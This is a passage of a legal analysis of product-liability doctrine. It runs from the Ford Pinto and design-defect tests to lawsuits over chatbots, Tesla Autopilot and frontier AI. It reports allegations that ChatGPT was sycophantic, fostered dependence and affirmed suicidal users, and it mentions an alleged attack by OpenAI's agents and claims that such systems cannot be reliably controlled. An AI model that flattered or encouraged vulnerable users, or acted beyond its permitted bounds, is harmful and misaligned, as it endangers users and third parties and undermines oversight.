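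Whether a safer alternative exists then depends largely on how the court defines the product. Suppose a toy gun fires hard pellets that can blind a child. If the court defines the product as a toy gun, one that fires soft pellets is a safer alternative. If it defines the product as a toy gun that fires hard pellets, there may be no alternative. A plaintiff can often avoid the exception by persuading the court to accept the broader definition, while the maker has reason to argue for the narrower one.

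### What happened with the Pinto

The Ford Pinto is the best-known example of a company weighing lives against costs, but people often misremember the case. In May 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger. The car stalled, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died a few days later, and Grimshaw survived with severe burns.

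In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal viewed the evidence in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs. On that view, Ford had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. The tank leaked in tests at 21 miles per hour. A crash could push the tank forward into bolts and a metal flange near the axle, which could puncture it.

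Several changes would have cost only a few dollars each. For example, a shield in front of the tank would have cost $2.35. For $15.30, Ford could have strengthened the rear structure, smoothed the axle, improved the bumper and added crush space. According to the evidence, these changes together would have made the tank safe when hit at 34 to 38 miles per hour by a car like the one that hit Gray.

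The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The trial judge gave him a choice between accepting a reduction of the punitive award to $3.5 million and facing a new trial. The appeals court rejected Ford's challenges to the verdict.

The famous calculation came from a different document, a Ford memo. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) claimed that Ford had delayed safety changes for eight years because its cost-benefit analysis showed that making them sooner would not be profitable. The magazine also published a table from the memo as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). In it, Ford estimated that an $11 change to each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. Ford valued each death at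 $200,000, each injury at $67,000 and each vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of only $49.5 million.

In a 1991 article, the law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story that Ford was calculating whether to fix the Pinto. According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, and it dealt with rollovers in American vehicles in general. The table's heading also refers to a rollover test. Ford assigned a dollar value to each life because the regulators did, and it did not compare the cost of repairs with the cost of lawsuits. The company wrote the memo in 1973, after it had built Gray's car.

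This correction does not clear Ford, because the jury had other evidence, including crash-test results and a 1971 report about the savings from delaying fuel-system changes. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run crash testing, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the cheap fixes but chose to save money.

The Pinto's safety record is also more mixed than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005) reports figures that Schwartz collected from the Pinto trials and government data. Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million cars each year, compared with 7.3 for compact and subcompact cars generally. Their overall death rate was below the subcompact average in 1975 and 1976. But in a separate analysis of 1975 to 1980, Pintos had a higher death rate in rear-end fires than other compacts, 2.74 against 2.24. Schwartz warned against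 reading too much into that comparison, partly because the rear-engine Volkswagen Beetle had its tank elsewhere and distorted the figures.

A car can be about as safe as its competitors and still have a defective fuel tank. Under section 2(b), the jury would compare the Pinto with the same car fitted with a shield or a stronger rear end. Ford could not defend the missing shield simply by showing that Pinto drivers died less often in other kinds of accident.

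### Whether juries punish cost-benefit analysis

Two weeks before Grimshaw's case went to the jury, the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Barker* that manufacturers could defend their designs by weighing risks against benefits. Danley describes Schwartz's concern that companies might still avoid this defense because jurors find it unconscionable to put a price on safety.

A later case suggested this concern was reasonable. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. According to Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, the award was partly a response to the company's analysis of the costs of burn injuries and design changes. Courts later reduced the award to about $1 billion.

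In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested how almost 500 jury-eligible people responded to corporate risk analysis. Each person considered a car accident, but the descriptions varied in whether and how the company had analyzed the risk. Companies that had weighed risks against costs were more likely to face punitive damages. Even a sound analysis did not help them, and participants tended to impose a larger penalty if the company used the higher value of life that government agencies use. That number seems to have served as an anchor, pulling participants' penalties toward it.

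This gives companies a perverse incentive. An engineer who values a life at $5 million will recommend more safety features than one who values it at $500,000, but the higher figure could increase the company's punishment if someone dies. A company might therefore decide that it is legally safest not to write down a figure. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found in another experiment that the effect also depends on how lawyers present the analysis. But he also found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

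In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reported that mock jurors made particularly large mistakes when an accident was unlikely but potentially very costly. State judges were less prone to error and less likely to expect zero risk.

These results are better evidence of a bias than of its size in real trials, where jurors spend days hearing witnesses and then argue with one another. MacCoun raised this limitation in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a response to Viscusi. He did not find the bias surprising after the publicity about the Pinto, although he repeated the mistaken story that Ford had rejected an $11 repair for that car. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticized a related study of jurors' hindsight that Viscusi and Reid Hastie had conducted with some funding from Exxon.

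Jurors may also reasonably object to some analyses, since a company that knowingly leaves a danger in place may deserve punishment. But a company that carefully studies a risk and makes a defensible decision can look much the same as one that knowingly sacrifices people for a small saving.

### What people are entitled to expect in Europe

European law uses the same test for manufacturing and design defects. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect". Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses and when it went on sale. A better product that appears later does not make an earlier one defective.

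Under this test, courts decide what people are *entitled* to expect, which may differ from what they actually expect. This distinguishes it from the similar-sounding American consumer-expectations test. A patient who knows nothing about how a pacemaker works may still be entitled to expect a very safe one.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this principle in *Boston Scientific* (2015). A manufacturer had discovered that a sealing component in some of its pacemakers could gradually fail and drain the battery early. It recommended that doctors consider replacing the devices and offered new ones for free. German health insurers sued to recover the cost of the original operations or the replacement surgery. The insurers could not show that the particular pacemakers removed from the patients were faulty.

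The court held that they did not have to. Because patients depend on pacemakers to stay alive, they are entitled to an especially high level of safety. If devices in a group have an abnormal risk of failure, a court can treat every device in the group as defective. The maker may also have to pay for the surgery needed to remove that risk. The case also involved defibrillators with a switch that could stick, and the national court had to decide whether surgery was necessary or whether turning off the switch would be enough.

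Under *Boston Scientific*, a maker may have to pay before its product has failed. This is unusual, and an American claim over a product that has not yet malfunctioned is usually much harder to win. The pacemakers in *Boston Scientific* were defective because their risk of failure was higher than patients were entitled to expect, so the ruling does not make every residual risk a defect.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 brought the European test into British law and remained in force after Britain left the EU, so British judges have had to decide how much safety that test requires. In 2001, a High Court judge held that people infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions could recover, even though there had been no way to detect the virus in some of the blood. He thought it was irrelevant whether the supplier could have avoided the danger.

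A different judge took a more flexible approach in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016). The steel stem of a man's artificial hip had broken about three years after surgery. The judge held that a court could consider the product's benefits, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, compliance with regulations, and the warnings given to surgeons. No single factor was decisive. He found that the hip was not defective.

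In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), more than 300 people sued over metal-on-metal artificial hips. The moving parts released tiny pieces of metal, which could damage surrounding tissue. The High Court held that the tendency to shed metal was not itself a defect, because every artificial hip wears and some eventually fail. The claimants had to show that DePuy's hips carried an abnormally high risk compared with other hips available when DePuy's went on the market. They lost because the statistical evidence did not show this.

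The British decisions bring the European test closer to risk-utility, although a claimant does not always have to identify a reasonable alternative design. They also show why the choice of comparison is so important, because a failure rate that looks unacceptable compared with a perfect artificial hip can look ordinary among the hips surgeons were actually using.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether a customer downloads it, uses it through the cloud or buys it inside a machine. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for physical injuries, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data.

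The directive keeps the test of whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. A product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Judges applying the test must consider cybersecurity requirements, recalls and the effects of a product's ability to learn after its release. A maker that still controls its software can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety.

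Claimants must still prove their case, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction causes the damage during ordinary use.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect is likely, and the maker can try to disprove it. Like *Barker*, this rule helps claimants who know less than the maker about how a product works. *Barker* helps them more, because they only have to show that the design caused the injury before the maker must defend the design.

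## Defect claims against chatbots and driving software

A product defect claim requires a product. Driving software usually counts as one because people buy it as part of a car. A chatbot is harder to classify because people use it through a website or app, nobody writes its replies in advance, and the developer can change the underlying model overnight.

The Third Restatement defines a product as a tangible thing that a business distributes, and extends the term to other things distributed and used in a similar way. People who provide a service, such as doctors and accountants, are generally liable only for negligence. A plaintiff therefore has to prove negligence if ChatGPT is a service, but if it is a product, a plaintiff in California can rely on *Barker*, which requires the developer to justify the design once the plaintiff has shown that it caused the injury.

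### Judging features separately

Social media companies argued before AI developers did that they provide services rather than products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two California decisions from 2023. In one, a state judge dismissed a negligent-design claim against Meta because Facebook connects its users and so resembles a service. In the other, a federal judge asked whether each disputed feature worked like a product, instead of classifying whole platforms. Under that approach, a parental control that fails can be defective regardless of what anyone posts.

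Focusing on features also helps plaintiffs avoid two other defenses. The First Amendment protects speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for publishing what other people write. Both defenses are weaker against a complaint about a missing age check than against one about a chatbot's message. Section 230 may not cover a chatbot's replies anyway, because the company's own model writes them.

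### What the court decided in Garcia

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages and that its characters presented themselves as real people. She argued that a safer app would have kept children away from sexual conversations and would not have presented its characters as human.

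Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue, including strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

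Conway held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She did not hold that every chatbot is a product. She reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Setzer, the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

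That line is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a reply that encourages suicide, because the reply is both words and a result of how the company trained the model. If plaintiffs can always blame the training, the exception for ideas and expressions will protect very little.

Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Google said it strongly disagreed with the decision, and Character.AI pointed to its safety features, including measures to prevent conversations about self-harm (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son*, 2025).

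In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for these systems, and that causation remains central.

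### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest group of chatbot cases is in California. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together 12 lawsuits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The lawyers who requested the grouping described eight of the suits in detail. All eight involve GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and deaths or injuries in or after April 2025. Five concern people who died by suicide, two of them under 18.

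The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT made users psychologically dependent by remembering intimate details from earlier conversations, imitating human empathy, and keeping people talking. They also say it was sycophantic, agreeing with users and affirming their feelings even when the users were delusional or suicidal. Their claims include negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. In four of the suits, the plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI was negligent *per se* because it broke a California law against helping someone commit suicide.

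The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, identified an unusually specific alternative design. They alleged that ChatGPT could already block requests for copyrighted material, but that OpenAI had chosen not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If this is correct, OpenAI can't easily argue that blocking was technically impossible. It could still argue that recognizing a suicidal person is harder than recognizing a request for song lyrics, and that cutting off the conversation might do harm.

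OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a court filing covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had described having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The advice to seek help could support OpenAI by suggesting that the safeguards worked, or the plaintiffs by suggesting that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

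*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines also rely on the consumer expectations test. They have a reasonable argument for using it. Ordinary people do not know how a language model works, but under *Soule* they may not need to if the failure is obvious enough. In another of the coordinated cases, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin indicated that it was time to end his life, and ChatGPT replied with an affectionate farewell. A juror might not need an engineer's testimony to conclude that a chatbot should not respond that way. A sycophantic tone that worsens someone's delusions over several months is more like the wheel bracket in *Soule*, and both sides would probably need experts.

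By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiffs include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death, did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias became suicidal, and helped him schedule social media posts to appear after he died.

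The rulings so far have dealt with how the cases are organized. The February order paused arguments over whether the complaints were legally valid until the cases had a coordinating judge. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central dispute in December. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings.

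A federal court might answer first. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, her death led to a lawsuit against OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued the company in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April the federal judge refused to wait for the state case because he doubted it would resolve everything.

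### When a user hurts someone else

The difference between a defective product and negligent conduct is especially clear in claims by third parties. In February 2026, a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. The families also allege that OpenAI was negligent, saying it should have told the authorities about her account, which had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning".

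A chatbot that challenged violent plans would be a safer design. Employees, not the chatbot, would call the police, so a failure to call fits better under negligence. Liability for that failure also requires a duty to act, which OpenAI disputes. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge if OpenAI's system had flagged the account.

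### What the states are suing over

State governments object to many of the same features but mostly rely on different laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive and unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It criticizes ChatGPT's humanlike conversation and a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default. It also alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers without disclosing in the advertisements that it could make mistakes.

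Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also criticize sycophancy, guardrails that users can easily evade, and the collection of children's data. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas filed its own consumer-protection suit the same month, and California sued in November over an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company.

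These complaints suggest some safer designs, such as stronger guardrails, better age checks and more testing before release. But to win a deception claim, a state has to show that the company misled people, not that a reasonable alternative design existed. OpenAI could fix that problem by changing its advertising without changing the model, so a victory for the states would do little to establish how much risk a chatbot may carry. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

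### Two verdicts on software design

No jury has yet decided a design-defect claim over a death linked to ChatGPT. Two verdicts about other software come close.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. When he reached down for a phone he had dropped, the car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that a safer car would have restricted Autopilot to the highways it was designed for and done more to make drivers pay attention. Tesla strengthened its driver monitoring in a 2023 recall, but it blamed McGee for the crash, pointing out that he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

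In August 2025, the jury found Tesla liable for a design defect and for failing to warn. It set compensation at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of that and McGee for the rest. It added $200 million in punitive damages, making Tesla's total about $243 million. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The plaintiffs mainly challenged the safeguards around imperfect driving software, including where it would operate and what it did when the driver stopped watching. The jury therefore did not have to decide how often such software is allowed to make a mistake. Plaintiffs can make a similar argument about chatbots. They may not need to show that OpenAI could have prevented every dangerous reply if it could have limited the harm when one occurred.

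In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. She blamed features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically, which the companies could have removed or limited. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta paying the larger share.

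*Benavides* was a defect verdict, while *K.G.M.* was a negligence verdict because the court in the Los Angeles litigation had ruled that social media platforms were not products for product liability purposes. The court allowed negligence claims to continue, so the jury could still examine the design, but the plaintiff had to prove that the companies had been careless. If judges decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, families could try negligence claims too.

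One verdict does not settle the thousands of similar claims against social media companies. Law360 reported in *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* that lawyers were still arguing in August 2026 over whether to combine the second and third test trials, which Meta's lawyer called "fundamentally different cases".

### A safer design when the answers vary

National Law Review suggests that chatbots may not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and its developer usually cannot point to a line of code that produced a particular sentence. A mower's longer rear deck, by contrast, is the same every time someone uses it. The publication quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot explain in any precise way why a generative AI system picks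 particular words or sometimes gets things wrong.

A plaintiff has to show that a different version of the model would have been less dangerous, but does not have to explain why the model produced a particular reply. An expert could test this by running the same conversation through both versions many times. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous reply in 30 runs out of 100, and a modified model does so in 3. The modification prevents about nine in ten of the dangerous replies, so it would more likely than not have prevented the one that led to the injury. If the modified model still gave dangerous replies in 20 runs, the modification would prevent only a third of them, and the plaintiff might lose on causation even though the new design was safer.

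The test would be harder to apply in real cases. Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months, and he would have written different messages if he had received different answers, so nobody can rerun his side of the conversation. The test also requires access to the original model, which OpenAI controls and may no longer offer to the public.

The simplest alternative is to add a guardrail, a second system that looks for signs of danger and then blocks a reply, shows a crisis line or ends the conversation. The developer can add it without retraining the model, so its cost and effect are easier to measure. Turning off memory by default is similarly simple.

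The main drawback of a guardrail is usually lost usefulness. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a person in real danger, and a filter detects 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 people who were in danger and 19,980 who were not. If the filter ended every flagged conversation, it would interrupt about 22 people who were not in danger for each person it might protect. Those wrongly flagged could include a novelist, a nursing student or someone grieving for a friend. Some of the 900 might be worse off if the chatbot suddenly stopped answering.

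Showing a crisis line would be much less disruptive than banning the subject, so whether a filter is a reasonable design could depend on how it responds. Plaintiffs would do better to propose a graduated response than a ban. They would also have to consider both the burden on every user and the benefit to the person who was hurt.

A different training method is harder to evaluate. If a company trains a model partly on users' ratings, the model may learn to agree with users because they rate agreement highly. The company could give those ratings less weight or reward the model for challenging delusions. But retraining affects many kinds of answer, and a model that flatters people less might also give less encouragement to users who need it. The Supreme Court of California recognized the same difficulty when it described moving a car's fuel tank. To evaluate a change in training, a jury would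 need test results covering much more than the conversation in the case.

The third option is a different release decision. The plaintiffs in San Francisco say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without enough safety testing. Under section 2(b), an alternative design is something safer that the maker could have sold, so withholding a product doesn't qualify. But the developer could have kept an earlier model in service while it tested the new one, and the earlier model is a real product that an expert can compare with the new one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had become too flattering. The rollback shows that returning to an older version is feasible, but not that the older version was safe enough.

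Some critics think juries should not make these decisions when a product's output is speech. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, one said that people should be able to create works without fearing liability for the behavior of "a tiny fraction of the audience". Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that calling something speech does not automatically protect it, and noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. The critic's concern is strongest for a novel or a film, which is the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot writes its reply for one person and may have access to that person's earlier messages.

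### The perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argued in July 2026 that existing law could punish developers for adding guardrails.

His argument starts with manufacturing defects. Under the Third Restatement, a maker is strictly liable when a unit departs from its intended design, and a malfunction counts as such a departure. This test works for an air bag because the maker intends it to inflate in response to certain physical triggers. If the bag responds as intended and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.

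AI developers often define a safety measure by its result, with instructions such as "filter harmful content" or "do not crash". Any harmful reply that gets through the filter then departs from what the developer intended. On a literal reading, the developer is strictly liable for every failure, even if the filter stops 99 harmful replies out of 100 and nobody knows how to stop the last one. Geistfeld calls this liability a "perfection tax".

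He would solve the problem by returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. A court would ask whether the guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a filter to remove all risk, so one harmful reply would not prove a malfunction.

Geistfeld has identified a weakness in the Restatement's wording, but its practical effect is uncertain. The eight San Francisco complaints allege defective design and failure to warn, and the lawyers' summary of them lists no manufacturing-defect claims. A developer that removed its filter to avoid manufacturing-defect liability would give plaintiffs an easy design-defect claim, because the filter would be the reasonable alternative design. A court could also avoid the problem by finding that the developer intended to build a filter with a known error rate rather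 than a perfect one.

His solution also depends heavily on warnings. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" raises the same concern the majority in *O'Brien* had about warning labels. A frightened 15-year-old may not understand what kind of mistake the notice refers to. The families in Tumbler Ridge were not using ChatGPT and had no reason to read its warnings.

### Declaring AI a product by statute

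Legislators could settle by statute whether AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and create a federal right to sue their developers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures, written by a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would treat a frontier model as a product, even if delivered as a service, and the developer as its manufacturer. A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. The developer could not use the model's autonomous or unexpected behavior as a defense.

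The bill keeps the existing defect tests but would also have courts consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, whether the developer had reasonable protections against misuse, and how thoroughly and independently it had tested the model before release. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defense. Developers would have to keep test results and safety records for at least six years, and a court could assume that any records they failed to produce were unfavorable to them. Keeping these records would help with the problem of replaying a conversation, although the bill does not expressly require a developer to preserve the old model itself.

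Many of these factors concern what the company did, so the bill would bring much of negligence law into a claim about the product. This could lengthen trials, but it would give jurors something more concrete to judge than a sentence the model produced. The bill would not cover a model built for a single task in a limited setting, so it could exclude some driving software. People injured by such software could still sue over the car.

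Developers would still have some defenses if the law called AI a product, because no statute can override the First Amendment and no state law can override Section 230. Juries would also still have to decide how many harmful replies are too many, whichever label applied. The Future of Life Institute's bill calls for "reasonable" testing and protections but sets no maximum failure rate, so a developer could follow every listed practice and still not know before release whether a court would find its model defective.

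## Public nuisance and abnormally dangerous activities

A design-defect claim usually assumes that the maker could have sold a safer version of its product. Two older doctrines concern the activity itself, and neither requires a court to decide whether an AI model is a product. Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the harm it causes. A court can order anyone who creates a public nuisance to change what they are doing or stop.

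### When care is not enough

Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors, which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, quotes in full. A judge is more likely to find an activity abnormally dangerous if it involves:

- a high degree of risk to other people, their land or their belongings
- a likelihood that any harm will be great
- a risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate
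- something that is not in common usage
- a place unsuited to the activity
- dangers that outweigh its value to the community

Posner (1990), writing for a federal appeals court in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.*, illustrated these factors with an 1822 New York case. A balloonist accidentally landed in a vegetable garden in New York City, and a crowd running to help him trampled the vegetables. Nobody could steer a balloon precisely at the time, so he had not been careless, but he still had to pay. Strict liability gave him a reason to fly outside the city, fly less often or give up ballooning, which negligence law would not have done because he was already taking as much care as he could.

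The case before Posner arose in January 1979, when a tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical used to make plastics, leaked at a rail yard just south of Chicago. Workers saw the liquid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. About a quarter of it escaped, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours. The railroad that ran the yard spent $981,022.75 on the cleanup and sued the chemical's manufacturer, American Cyanamid, which had leased and loaded the car.

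The trial judge held the manufacturer strictly liable, mainly because the yard was next to a residential area. The appeals court reversed the ruling. Posner reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak, and that the chemical had not eaten through the tank. If companies maintain their tank cars properly, the danger of a spill is negligible, so negligence law can deal with the problem. Sending the chemical around Chicago would not necessarily help either, because American rail lines meet in large cities and a detour could mean a longer journey on worse track.

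Sykes agrees with the result but doubts that the Restatement's factors are a sound way to choose between negligence and strict liability. He would have preferred a ruling that the railroad had accepted the risk, since it was in the business of moving such cars.

The American Law Institute later shortened the test. Under section 20 of the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a separate factor, so a defendant cannot avoid liability simply by showing that its work is useful.

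### Whether frontier AI would qualify

Under either version, the hardest question for AI is whether reasonable care could prevent the harm. The plaintiffs in two lawsuits filed in November 2026 disagree on this. California alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack by its AI agents and lacked adequate safeguards, while a group of nonprofits alleges that no reliable method exists to control such systems. The attack resembles the leaking tank car if California is right, and negligence law can handle it, but frontier AI is more like the balloon if the nonprofits are right. A developer contesting strict liability would then have to argue that more care would have prevented the accident, which could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

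Section 20 might not cover deliberate misuse, because it applies only to risks that remain when everyone takes reasonable care. Someone who uses a model to build a weapon is not taking reasonable care, so a court could decide that the risk fails this test. Courts have generally refused to treat gun sales as abnormally dangerous, partly because the danger comes from what buyers do with the guns. An accident in which a developer loses control of its own agents fits the test better. The harm must still be physical, so stolen data might not count.

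Common usage is also open to argument. Many people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models. The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* judged common usage by how many people took part in the activity, and found that very few shipped acrylonitrile by the tank car. But the comments to section 20 treat electric power lines as common because they run throughout a community, even if one company operates them all. A developer could compare its models to power lines.

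Even if this argument succeeded, a developer would generally be strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes its activity abnormally dangerous, not for every mistake its model makes. A company that transports dynamite is strictly liable if the truck explodes, but not if the truck hits a pedestrian. Similarly, if a court imposed strict liability for runaway cyberattacks, negligence and product liability law would still govern harm from bad medical advice.

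### The strict-liability bill

Legislators could remove the uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, another of the institute's model bills, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It would apply to developers that had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and only when a model caused one of four kinds of catastrophe:

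- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss, but a developer that paid could recover a share from the others. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers others need to run and modify it, would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and developers could not shift the cost onto them by contract.

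The best argument in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is the familiar one that victims cannot easily prove carelessness from outside the company. Posner recognized a similar problem in a Washington case where a gasoline tanker's explosion could have destroyed the evidence of negligence. But an AI developer's records may survive a disaster, and a court can order the company to hand them over. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would also help victims reach a jury while keeping negligence as the standard.

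The bill does not let a developer subtract the harm its model prevents from the harm it causes. Suppose doctors use a model that saves 5,000 lives in a year, and its errors cause 120 deaths. Because the bill adds up deaths over any 12-month period, these would count as a catastrophe, and the developer would have to pay for all 120. A court applying negligence law, however, could weigh the lives saved. Ramakrishnan's general objection is therefore strongest for a widely used model that does much good.

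The bill's thresholds are another problem. If a model caused 99 deaths, the families would have to rely on other laws, but one more death would make the developer strictly liable for all 100. Although the bill is meant to make proof easier, each family would also have to show that the developer's models had killed at least 99 other people.

A developer may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the bill would not require it to buy insurance. Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk, according to the nonprofits' complaint. The bill would make developers liable for catastrophic harm, but it would not define how much risk is acceptable or limit how dangerous a model they could release. A state attorney general could, however, ask for an injunction.

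### What makes a nuisance public

Nuisance law can impose a limit directly. Kendrick's *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* gives the usual definition of a public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. Blocking a highway and polluting a river are traditional examples. Harming many people is not enough by itself to create a public nuisance. If a thousand people each buy a defective mower, they have a thousand private claims, because the public has no common right to a safe mower.

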